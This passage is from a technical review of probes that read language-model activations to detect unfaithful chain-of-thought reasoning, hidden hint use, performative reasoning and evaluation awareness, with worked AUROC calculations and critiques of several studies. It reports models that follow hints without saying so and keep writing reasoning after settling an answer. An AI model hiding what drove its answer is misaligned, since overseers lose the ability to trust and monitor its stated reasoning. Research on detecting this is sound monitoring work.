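|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, ARC-Easy | 45% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, ARC-Easy | 39% | 65% |
| Gemma-3 4B, StrategyQA | 0% | 0% |

The unlearning percentages cover only the cases that the method can handle, in which the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots is almost the same as removing it, so the filler test should label most of these cases unfaithful, including most of those that the unlearning test labels faithful. A probe that matched one test's labels perfectly would therefore do badly on the other's.

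### Cases built to have a known cause

Researchers can also create the ground truth themselves. Zaman and Srivastava do this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by editing what a model knows. For example, if an edit makes the model treat a singer as a lawyer, an explanation that relies on her being a lawyer is faithful and one that gives her another profession isn't. Prominent metrics often failed to beat random baselines in this work, according to a summary by Angdembay and colleagues.

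They also cite a 2026 study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in which metrics that alter the reasoning had AUROCs below 0.5 against a constructed ground truth. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the tasks in that study as ones whose outputs reveal the computation. For example, two methods might give different answers to a puzzle, so the model's answer would show which method it used. Such labels are more trustworthy than the others, but they exist only for tasks with this structure. If a test fails on these labels, there is reason to doubt its results on any task, and it may still fail on ordinary questions even if it passes.

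A constructed label can also be accurate but capture the wrong phenomenon. Angdembay and colleagues gave seven models the right answers to maths problems and told them to write justifications. They compared these justifications with the models' own solutions to the same problems. Probes could distinguish the two in every model, even though the instruction was left out of their input. But when the researchers tested Llama's probe on the human labels, its average AUROC across layers was 0.43 for wrong answers and 0.56 for right answers, and the score for right answers was not clearly above chance.

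Probes trained on hints transferred better, but only in some settings. The researchers took problems the model had answered wrongly, hinted at the right answer, and kept the responses that switched to it without mentioning the hint. A probe trained on these responses in Llama averaged 0.62 on human labels for wrong answers, but the equivalent probe in Qwen did no better than chance.

The hint labels are also uncertain, because in many cases the model may have switched answers by chance and not because of the hint. When the researchers asked the same questions once more without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Any label that compares a single run with a hint to a single run without one has this problem if the model samples its answers at random. Several runs of each kind would give an estimate of how much the hint changed the odds, but would not show whether it decided the answer in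 a particular run.

### How random errors lower a probe's score

The following calculation doesn't come from any of these studies and uses only the definition of the AUROC. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that each label has a probability *e* of being wrong, regardless of the activations. Let *A* be the AUROC that the probe would have with perfect labels. Now draw one example labelled positive and one labelled negative:

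| Labels | Probability | Chance that the probe scores the "positive" higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | (1 − e)² | A |
| One right, one wrong | 2e(1 − e) | 0.5 |
| Both wrong | e² | 1 − A |

When exactly one label is wrong, both examples really belong to the same class, so the probe can only guess. Multiplying the probabilities by the chances and adding them up gives

measured AUROC = A(1 − e)² + e(1 − e) + (1 − A)e² = A(1 − 2e) + e

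A perfect probe has a measured AUROC of 0.90 if 10% of the labels are wrong, 0.80 if 20% are, and 0.70 if 30% are. With 30% of the labels wrong, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.66.

Real judges often make one kind of mistake more than the other, and the classes are often unequal. The same reasoning then gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(p − q)

where *p* is the share of examples labelled positive that really are positive, and *q* is the share of examples labelled negative that are actually positive. For the gpt-oss-20b judge, *p* is 5/14 and *q* is 11/86, so a perfect probe would appear to score only 0.61. The simpler formula would have given 0.80 for a judge that is right 80% of the time, so a judge's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how much it distorts the results. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also tested GPT-4o on the same 100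 responses. It had 87% accuracy and 80% precision, which would allow a perfect probe to reach about 0.84.

Errors in the training labels also make a probe less accurate when there is little data. For a probe based on the difference in means, random errors shrink the estimated difference but don't change its expected direction, so they would be harmless with unlimited examples. With 277 examples and 3,840 directions, the earlier calculation for small samples gave an AUROC of 0.64. Adding 10% errors to both the training and test labels lowers it to about 0.59, and 20% lowers it to about 0.55. Label errors increase the number of examples a probe needs, so small samples and noisy labels are partly the same explanation.

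Random sampling has a similar effect on probes that read activations before the model starts writing. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of mentioning the hint on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. A probe that estimated these chances exactly would still have an AUROC of only 0.80, because the activations don't determine which words the model will sample.

### Labels for the wrong property, or for several at once

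Systematic labeling errors don't average out with more data, and they can raise or lower a probe's score. A probe that detected faithfulness perfectly could score below 0.5 on labels from step removal, while one that detected only wrong answers would score moderately well on FaithCoT-Bench. Neither score would be strong evidence about how the model encodes faithfulness.

The label "unfaithful" can also cover several different phenomena. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes models that argue for "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X. It also describes models that silently correct their own mistakes, and others that use clearly illogical shortcuts in hard maths problems. These behaviours may have little in common inside the model.

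If each kind has its own direction, one linear probe can still detect them all by summing the directions, but it also picks up noise from each. Suppose *k* equally common kinds each shift the activations by three standard deviations along a different perpendicular direction. A probe that weights them equally has an AUROC of Φ(3/√(2k)), with Φ as in the small-sample calculation. That is 0.98 for one kind, 0.93 for two and 0.77 for eight, the number of signs that Shen and colleagues distinguish. The AUROC is lower still if some kinds shift the activations in opposite directions, because those shifts cancel out.

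Truth labels are pooled too, and Ying and colleagues' joint truth probe worked despite this. Pooled labels require more varied training data, but a linear probe may still work with them.

### Whether bad labels explain the weak probes for hint mention

Nguyen and colleagues' GPQA probes had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.70, on a label that a judge can check by reading the text. If the true AUROC were 0.95, about what Ying and colleagues' probe achieved on sycophantic lies, random errors alone would have to affect 28 to 38% of the test labels to produce the GPQA scores.

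Error rates that high are hard to reconcile with the MMLU results, for which the researchers used the same judge. If the classes are balanced and the judge mislabels a random fraction *e* of responses, even a perfect probe can score only about 1 − *e*. The best MMLU probe scored 0.98, so the judge can't have made many random mistakes for that hint. It may have done worse on GPQA if the responses there were longer or mentioned the hint less clearly, but its error rate would have to be more than ten times higher to reach those levels.

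Young's comparison also suggests a lower error rate, at least for some hints. For hints hidden in grading code, the patterns and panel disagreed with Sonnet on 19% of responses. If the two methods made independent random errors at the same rate, that rate would be about 11%, and a perfect probe could still reach 0.89. Some of the disagreement must also come from the two methods answering different questions. The best check would be for people to label a hundred of the GPQA responses by hand and compare their labels with the judge's.

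The researchers trained and tested the probes on whether the text mentions a hint, so the difference between mentioning a hint and being faithful doesn't explain the low scores either. But a mention is a first-order property of the text, which limits what the scores can show about metacognition.

The label combines responses that rely on the professor with ones that mention him and then ignore or reject his view, which could lower the scores somewhat. In Young's data, Sonnet judged that the hint wasn't a reason for the answer in 45% of the sycophancy cases that the patterns and panel had counted as acknowledgments. But in the calculation above, pooling two kinds of response lowers the AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.93, and the MMLU labels combine the same kinds. Small training sets are a more plausible reason for the weak GPQA probes than bad labels, and so is averaging over long responses, which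 can dilute a short mention. But bad labels remain a serious explanation for low scores from probes meant to detect what caused an answer, since label errors could make even a perfect probe score poorly.

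## Answers, correctness and hint use read from activations

Researchers can label some properties of a chain of thought without interpreting the text. They can record which answer the model gives, check it against the answer key, delete a step to see whether the answer changes, or ask the question again without a hint. Probes trained on such labels often do well, with some AUROCs above 0.99. These results would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if the properties were metacognitive, but most of the properties look first-order. The main exception is whether a hint changed the answer, which depends on comparing two runs.

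### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins to reason. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about the battle of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. Each probe was a difference in means computed from 500 examples and tested on 500 others. The options appeared in random order, so the probe had to predict "yes" or "no" rather than the letter A or B.

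These are the AUROCs for the Qwen models:

| Questions | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Socially acceptable actions | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Plausible statements about sports | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

The anachronism probes predicted the model's answers, including its mistakes. The smallest Qwen model got only 67% of these questions right after reasoning, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988. A perfect detector of real anachronisms would have scored about 0.67 if the model's mistakes were spread evenly between "yes" and "no".

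But an answer that a probe can predict in advance may still depend on the reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning on anachronism questions with dots, the models usually kept their answers, changing between 2 and 14% of them. When the replacement was reasoning that argued for the wrong answer, the models changed between 52 and 78%.

The researchers then steered along the probe directions and flipped more than half of the answers. Random orthogonal vectors of the same length had less effect. However, they added the vector at every token after the prompt, so it was still acting when the model wrote its answer. The experiment shows that the direction can change the answer, but not that the model had settled on one before reasoning. Adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt would test that better.

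Some steered models reasoned correctly and then gave the opposite answer. One stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. Other models invented facts to support the new answer, which the researchers take as a sign that the models could still reason. But a language-model judge found both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow in 108 of 200 randomly sampled flipped answers. Steering may simply have damaged the reasoning in many of these cases.

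The probes seem to detect concepts about the question. When the researchers converted the probe directions into words from the model's vocabulary, the closest matches included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social questions. They conclude that the probes don't recover a feature that means "my answer is A". On this interpretation, the property is first-order because it concerns the sentence under discussion, not the model's reasoning about it.

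The same method worked less well on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. The method's AUROC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had almost no more effect than random vectors did. The researchers suggest that such models do more of their reasoning in the chain of thought itself.

### When the answer becomes readable

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped the chain of thought at various points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: using a probe, making the model answer immediately, and asking a second language model to infer the answer from the text so far.

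On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text gave the answer away only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, all three methods started much lower and improved more gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the text reader improved. A value near zero means that the answer became readable in the activations and in the text at about the same rate:

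| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* if the model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing without revealing it. In one example, a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted an answer with over 90% confidence from the first step. The model nevertheless wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

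The size of the gap depends partly on the instructions to the text reader. The researchers told it not to solve the question, and to reply "N/A" unless the text showed a clear preference. With looser instructions, it would probably have guessed more answers early on. Later reasoning can also still change the answer after the probe becomes confident. On a question about Python, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured an answer that fits Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. The model then identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the answer favoured in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

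Expressions of doubt seem to reflect the model's internal confidence to some extent. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occurred 0.020 times per step in MMLU responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 0.045 times per step in the rest. This may only mean that harder questions produce both lower confidence and more backtracking. Whether these moments coincided with jumps in the probe's confidence varied between models and datasets.

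Boppana and colleagues also found a property that an ordinary linear probe couldn't read, although it has nothing to do with faithfulness. A linear probe applied to one token at a time predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with 31.9% accuracy, when chance was about 28%. An *attention probe*, which learns which tokens to read, reached 88.0%. In its simplest form, it computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (w · xₜ), with aₜ proportional to exp(q · xₜ)

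where xₜ is the activation vector at token t, w reads the answer, and q determines how much weight each token gets. The weights aₜ add up to 1.

The answer may be linearly encoded at a few tokens, and the single-token probe may have failed because it had to work at every token. The labels were also harder to decode than those of Cox and colleagues. "Implausible" means the same thing in every question, but B stands for different content each time, so the model has to link the content of its answer to the right letter. The linear probe's failure is therefore very weak evidence about whether a property is metacognitive.

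The mismatch that makes reasoning performative is closer to metacognition, but the researchers found it by comparing the probe with a reader of the text, and the model may not encode it at all. This may not matter for monitoring, since comparing two first-order readings can reveal a mismatch that the model never computes.

### Whether the answer is correct

A linear probe can appear to detect errors when it is detecting uncertainty. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* by training ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The models answered without a chain of thought. They trained a linear probe together with small adapters that changed the model's processing, so the training could have created new information. The results therefore show what models can learn to encode,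 which may differ from what they already encode.

They defined accuracy as the probability that the model gave to the right option. They compared this with *output consistency*, a measure of how concentrated the probabilities were:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when all options are equally likely. If a model puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of three others, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. Only a signal that tracks accuracy would warn us about such a confident mistake.

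Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (r = 0.04). After training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on topics held out of training. But on most of the datasets, the predictions correlated more strongly with the consistency of the model's answers than with their accuracy. On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high ratings to many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong answer.

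In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions were very similar to the training questions, so the model could have learned which kinds of calculation it usually gets right. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on medicine or general science, the predictions followed consistency again. When they attached the probe to the middle of the network, the predictions also largely stopped tracking accuracy but still tracked consistency.

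The researchers describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition because the model reads a property of its own internal state. But the model can read that state without any monitoring, just as it could put 90% on option B without monitoring in the earlier discussion of confidence. The researchers compare accuracy tracking to the knowledge of an outside observer, who could learn from examples which topics the model is good at. Accuracy tracking doesn't require the model to inspect how it reached an answer either.

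Correctness during a chain of thought may be easier to detect, because the reasoning contains evidence of it. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who trained a small neural network to predict from activations whether a model's intermediate answers were correct, and used it to stop the reasoning early. But a wrong intermediate answer often follows from a visible mistake in the calculation, and a network that detected such mistakes would be detecting a first-order property of the text.

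### Which steps matter

A reasoning step's contribution to the answer sounds more clearly metacognitive. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied this contribution in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, using five reasoning models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters. They chose maths problems that the models solved with reasoning but usually got wrong without it, which avoids many cases where a model could fill in a missing step itself.

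For each chain of thought, they looked for a short set of steps that still led to the right answer in at least four of five attempts. They chose which steps to try removing by using gradients, which estimate how strongly each step affects later ones. They labelled steps with little estimated influence on the answer as removable, and the steps left after all the deletions as important. Across models and datasets, the remaining steps made up 18 to 31% of the reasoning.

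A small neural network distinguished important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, where 50% is chance. It read the language model's activations from all layers, averaged over the tokens of a step. Since those activations depend only on the step and the text before it, the information was available before the language model wrote the later steps that used it. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers gave the language model the step without its context. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which was given only the text and no training for the task, never exceeded 60%.

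Nikankin and colleagues left out of the labels steps that had some influence but turned out to be removable, which makes the task somewhat easier than it sounds. The gradient method was also only slightly better than trying deletions in a random order. On one dataset, GPT-OSS-20B kept 23.0% of the steps with gradients and 26.2% with a random order. For OLMo-3 on the same dataset, the random order kept fewer steps, 24.1% against 26.3%.

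The researchers fed one model's reasoning into a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations to predict which steps had mattered in the first model's reasoning. This probe was as accurate as one trained on the first model's own activations, so it didn't need access to the computation that produced the reasoning. It may detect which steps are important to the argument, much as a mathematician can mark the essential lines of someone else's proof. That would make step importance a first-order property of the text, unless the two models happen to monitor their reasoning in the same way.

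### Whether a hint changed the answer

The property closest to what a faithfulness detector must detect is whether a hint changed the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin's study is the most direct test, because it compares answers with and without the hint and excludes responses that mention it. They also used many more examples than Nguyen and colleagues, with 3,200 training questions from MMLU alone before filtering and setting some aside for validation. Each question had a hinted prompt for every option. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain why an answer changed.

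Probes that read activations from the end of the chain of thought detected motivated reasoning better than GPT-5-nano did from the whole text. Probes that read activations before the reasoning started predicted whether the model would switch to the hinted option about as well as GPT-5-nano did.

The probes were Recursive Feature Machines, which compare a new activation vector with the training examples. The similarity between two vectors is

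K(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)) / L)

where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The matrix M stretches distances along directions that help predict the label, and the method updates it over ten rounds of training. Unlike a linear probe, this method can learn that a hint towards B means one thing when the model leans towards B and another when it leans towards A, which may explain why it outperformed linear probes here.

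A probe can score well without detecting the hint's influence, because the label is also correlated with whether the answer is right. Suppose the model gets 70% of four-option questions right without a hint, and follows hints equally often whichever option they suggest. Then 70% of aligned answers are right, but only 10% of motivated ones are, because the model usually switches away from a right answer. A perfect detector of wrong answers would therefore separate motivated from aligned cases with an AUROC of 0.80, without using any information about the hint. Comparing only motivated and aligned cases that end in a wrong answer would prevent a probe from scoring well this way.

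Angdembay and colleagues held correctness fixed by hinting at the right answer, so that the hinted and comparison responses both ended correctly. In one example, Llama answered E to an algebra problem, then wrote a plausible derivation of B when a hint pointed to B. But the model had got the problems in the hinted group wrong unaided, so a probe could be detecting difficulty instead of hint use. On reasoning labelled by people, with correctness held fixed, linear probes had some success detecting unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers in Llama and behind right answers in Qwen.

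*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses linear probes to detect reliance on a hint. The labels are based on how much the hint changes the probability of the suggested answer, with a threshold of 0.1, so they can capture an influence too weak to change the answer. The probe reads activations at the answer letter, when the reasoning is complete. The model has just processed or produced the answer at that point, so a probe might do well partly by checking whether the answer matches the hint. The study uses the probe in training to bring the stated reasoning closer to what the probe detects, then checks the improvement with a separate measure based on changed answers.

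### When a comparison defeats a linear probe

Some faithfulness labels should be hard for linear probes even if the model encodes everything relevant linearly, for a reason that none of these studies gives. Let u be 1 if the model used the hint and 0 otherwise, and let m be 1 if it mentioned the hint and 0 otherwise. The table shows all four cases, with shares from Nguyen and colleagues' results for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU without steering. A hint counts as used if the model chose the hinted option.

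| Used the hint (u) | Mentioned it (m) | Share of responses | u − m | Used but not mentioned? | Do use and mention agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | 22% | 0 | No | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 28% | 0 | No | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 40% | −1 | No | No |

A linear probe can detect hidden use perfectly by computing u − m and setting a threshold of 0.5, because only the hidden-use case scores above it.

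No linear probe can perfectly detect whether use and mention of a hint agree, because the two cases where they disagree are diagonally opposite corners of a square, as in the earlier toy model.

How much this matters depends on how common each case is. All four were equally common in the toy model. With the shares in the table, responses that mention the hint without following it make up 80% of the disagreements, so a linear probe could reach an AUROC of 0.80 by detecting them. For monitoring, the cases that matter are those of hidden use, and the probe would still rank all of them wrongly.

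The argument doesn't explain every weak probe for hidden use. Suppose the model encodes u and m along perpendicular directions, and a probe for either one has an AUROC of 0.98. With the shares in the table, adding the noise from both directions lowers the AUROC for hidden use only to about 0.96. If a well-trained probe does much worse, there must be another cause. The problem is most likely with u, because the model may not encode whether it used the hint.

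In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, whether the model counts as using a hint depends on whether the hinted option, h, matches the option that the model would choose without the hint, a. Even if the activations encode both h and a linearly, a linear probe can only add up contributions from each. When all four options are equally common as h and as a among both matches and mismatches, any such sum has the same average for the two groups. A linear probe can then do little to separate them unless it can use the correctness shortcut or a signal in the activations that marks a conflict between h and a.

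The alternative to a single probe is to read the two variables separately and then compare the readings. If both are accurate, this works whether or not the model itself compares the variables.

### Why the choice of token matters

Hidden use of a hint is also settled only when the reasoning ends. Until then, a model that has relied on the hint may still mention it, and a model that favours the hinted answer may still switch to another answer. A probe that reads an earlier token can at best predict the outcome. Averaging activations over the whole response mixes tokens from before and after the outcome was settled.

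Averaging activations over all the tokens can make a probe much worse at detecting hidden use. Suppose the average activations for hidden use and other responses differ by three standard deviations in the last 20% of the reasoning and not at all before that. A probe at the end has an AUROC of 0.98. Averaging over all the tokens shrinks the difference to 0.6 standard deviations. If the variation between responses comes from something constant throughout, such as the topic, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the AUROC falls to 0.66. If most of the variation is random from token to token, averaging also cancels much of the noise, so the AUROC falls less.

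Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes recovered the hinted option accurately at the start of the chain of thought, did little better than chance in the middle, and improved again towards the end. The model may still have had access to the hint in the middle, since attention can retrieve information from earlier tokens. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that hint-related tokens often surface near the word "answer" and at transitions such as "however". A probe that weights every token equally would dilute the signal at such positions, while an attention probe could learn to give them more weight.

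Nguyen and colleagues' probes scored lower on GPQA than on MMLU, and timing may also contribute to this gap. DeepSeek-R1 settles on an answer later for GPQA questions. If small models do the same, and if the probes averaged over the whole response, more of the averaged tokens would come from before the outcome was clear.

A first-order property can have both difficulties. Suppose a probe had to detect whether the culprit in a detective story is the character the narrator first accused. The label depends on comparing two characters and becomes definite only at the end, so a linear probe that averages activations over the story should do badly even if it can easily identify each character. Probes for faithfulness can do badly for the same reasons, even if the model has no special code for reasoning about reasoning.

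## Probes for effort, self-assessed ability and evaluation awareness

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes can read six "functional metacognitive states" almost perfectly in large models. The states are evaluation awareness, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, computational effort, audience expertise and intentionality (whether the model keeps strictly to the task). The researchers took each label from the instruction in the prompt, so a probe could do just as well by detecting the instruction. If the probes do detect how a model views its own abilities and situation, then ordinary linear directions encode metacognition, which would undermine the hypothesis.

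### Six pairs of instructions

Li and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of prompts for each state. The prompts in a pair ask the same question and differ only in their opening instruction. For effort, one instruction tells the model to give only the final answer immediately, and the other tells it to take its time and show all its reasoning. For self-assessed capability, one tells the model that it is a mathematical expert with years of experience, and the other that it is a small model that often makes mistakes.

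They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt and trained a logistic regression at every layer to predict which instruction the model had received. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table gives the average accuracy over the six states, where chance is 0.50:

| Model | Held-out prompts, best layer | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
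| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3, 235B | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Llama-4-Scout, 109B | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The probes for the two largest models were probably tested on very few examples. Holding out a fifth of 400 prompts leaves 80 for testing, but every layer accuracy reported for Qwen3-235B and Llama-4-Scout is a multiple of 1/7, which suggests a test set of only seven. This hardly matters for Qwen, where most of the probes stay at 1.00 from the second layer to the last. But Llama's 0.74 is very little evidence that it encodes these states, because a probe guessing at random on seven prompts would average 0.78 at its best layer if the layers amounted to ten independent attempts.

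The rise in probe scores with model size is also hard to interpret. In the smallest Qwen model, the intentionality probe scored 0.50, yet the same instructions clearly changed the model's responses. Information about the instruction must have reached the output by another route, perhaps through attention to earlier tokens during the response. The trend may partly reflect how much of that information reaches the last prompt token, rather than whether the model encodes the state at all.

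### Words in the prompt or a state of the model

In the 30B Qwen model, the effort probe was already perfect after the first layer, which has had little opportunity to work out what the instruction means. The attention step in that layer adds

Σₜ aₜ V eₜ

to the last token's vector, where eₜ is the embedding of token t, V is a fixed matrix, and the weights aₜ determine how much each token contributes. An embedding depends only on the token itself and not on the words around it. The layer then processes this sum further, but the probe still has something close to a weighted count of the words in the prompt. Words such as "immediately" would be enough to give the instruction away. The evaluation-awareness probe scored 0.99 at the same layer.

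Probe accuracy rose more gradually for two other states, from 0.64 after the first layer to 0.99 for audience expertise, and from 0.81 to 1.00 for intentionality. Li and colleagues think that deeper layers refine these higher-level states. They may be right, but accuracy would also rise this way if deeper layers just represented the wording in a form that is easier to separate.

Most of the labels also describe first-order properties, such as who will read the answer, whether mistakes have consequences and whether someone will score the answer. Self-assessed capability comes closest to metacognition, but its label records what the prompt claims about the model. If the prompt says the model often makes mistakes, the model may still have high confidence in its answer to 7 × 8. Kumar's deception probes had the same problem, since they detected the instruction to lie even when the model answered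 truthfully.

The six probe directions were nearly orthogonal, with no cosine above 0.25 and an average below 0.06 in every model. Li and colleagues conclude that the states are structurally independent, but probes that recognise six different pairs of sentences would probably be nearly orthogonal too. Low cosines are also weak evidence about function, as Ying and colleagues' truth directions showed.

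### Do transfer and steering answer the objection?

Li and colleagues argue that a probe that had learned a shortcut specific to maths problems would fail on trivia. That is correct, but the SimpleQA prompts use the same instructions as the training prompts, so a probe that detects "Explain to a PhD researcher" will work whatever question follows. The transfer test therefore rules out shortcuts based on the question, which the paired design had already controlled for, but not shortcuts based on the instruction.

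They also note that the 14B model's probes did better on SimpleQA than on their own held-out prompts, which they consider incompatible with a shortcut. A simpler explanation is that SimpleQA questions are short, so the instruction makes up more of the prompt and leaves a stronger trace at the last token. This would also help explain why the smallest model's intentionality probe scored 0.50 on long multiple-choice questions but 0.84 on SimpleQA.

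Steering could provide better evidence. The researchers added each probe's direction, scaled to length one, while the model solved maths problems. They scored the responses on features such as length, headings and hedging phrases, with hand-tuned weights. In the 30B model, the instructions and the steering vectors changed these scores by very different amounts:

| State | Effect of the instruction | Effect of steering |
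|---|---|---|
| Computational effort | +4.79 | +0.44 |
| Intentionality | +3.31 | +0.13 |
| Self-assessed capability | +1.88 | −0.14 |
| Audience expertise | +1.82 | −0.04 |
| Evaluation awareness | +0.64 | −0.18 |
| Perceived risk | +0.12 | −0.12 |

Four of the six vectors moved the scores in the opposite direction from the instructions they came from. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal for evaluation awareness to a polarity mismatch between the probe and the behavioural score. But the instruction itself raised that score in this model, so the score's polarity does not explain the reversal.

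Steering moved the score in the predicted direction in 15 of 30 cases across the five models and six states, and in 16 of 30 when the researchers added all six vectors at once. They emphasise the 30B model, where five of six scores rose, but chance alone would give about 15 of 30 overall. They don't report a control with random vectors.

The accuracy gains also amount to only a few questions. The 14B model answered seven of 16 questions correctly (44%) when steered towards high capability, four (25%) when steered the other way, and six when unsteered. The evidence for a real effect is strongest for effort. Its vector shortened the 30B model's responses from 686 words to 491 on average, and the score also moved in the expected direction in the smallest model, which the researchers tested on 200 questions. However, a vector that shortens responses may encode the instruction to be brief rather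 than how much effort the model is making.

Audience expertise was almost perfectly decodable in the 30B model but barely steerable. Li and colleagues call it "read-only", meaning that later layers don't use it. But the models do use information about the audience. When asked about a Martian meteorite, the 14B model wrote about biosignatures for the PhD researcher and about a rock from Mars for the five-year-old. The steering result shows only that a small push along this direction had little effect on maths problems, where technical vocabulary has little place. In the 235B model, the same kind of push changed the score by −0.50, so the direction isn't reliably inert. As with cue acknowledgment, a gap between decoding and steering can come from a poor choice of vector.

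### MeCo's "meta-cognition" direction

A year earlier, a separate team, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), raised the same question in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*. They wanted a model to call external tools, such as a search engine, only when it needed them. Their method, MeCo, starts with two instructions. One describes an assistant with "strong meta-cognition" that is constantly aware of its limitations, and the other describes an assistant with weak meta-cognition that struggles to assess them. The same query and written answer follow both instructions. They subtract one set of activations from the other and use the main direction along which the differences vary as the meta-cognition probe.

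The probe distinguished the two instructions almost perfectly on held-out examples, but this result is open to the same objection as those for the six states. MeCo also has an independent test, because whether a query needs a tool doesn't depend on either instruction. The model first answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it needs a tool, and the probe's score on that first token determines whether to keep or reverse the answer. On the Metatool benchmark, this raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 58.3% to 74.0% with a short prompt, while adjusting the threshold on the model's own probability of "Yes" reached only 62.7%. When the decision was whether to look up information, the method had almost no advantage (76% compared with 75%).

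The probe evidently picks up something useful, but probably not the quality of the model's self-assessment. If it did, correct answers should score higher whether they were "Yes" or "No". Instead, the MeCo researchers found that correct "Yes" answers scored higher than incorrect ones, while correct "No" answers scored lower than incorrect ones. They attribute this to the embeddings of the two tokens. Sorting the same results by what the query needed suggests another explanation:

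| Model's answer | Query needs a tool | Query doesn't need a tool |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Higher score (correct) | Lower score (incorrect) |
| "No" | Higher score (incorrect) | Lower score (correct) |

In both rows, the score is higher when the query needs a tool. The direction may encode something like "this request needs outside help", which fits an instruction about limitations. The higher score could come from the model's knowledge of what it can do, or just from the request, since a question about today's weather needs a tool whichever model receives it. A classifier given only the query text would help separate these two explanations.

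### How much the wording matters

Researchers have studied this confound most closely for evaluation awareness. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. Another model then rewrote user requests in benchmark format, for instance as multiple-choice questions, and the probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluations. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the format rather than the tone.

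When Devbunova trained a probe on data that included both formats in both contexts, the error fell to 7.2%. She concludes that the probe had learned the context. But the conversational "evaluation" prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, which contain little to suggest a test. The new probe classified all of them as evaluations, so it may have learned to recognise the dataset.

The choice among reasonable wordings can reverse a conclusion about model size. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put all 36 combinations around identical tasks. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.82 to +0.94 when only the ordinary-use wording changed. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. The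 rise from 0.63 to 1.00 in the six-state study is therefore hard to attribute to the models themselves, because that study used fixed instructions for each state.

Directions built from the same wording but different questions had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37. Unrelated directions would normally have a cosine well below 0.37, so the wordings have something in common. Averaging over many wordings might isolate what they share, although that could still be a feature of the language used to describe tests.

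### Labels from the model's behaviour

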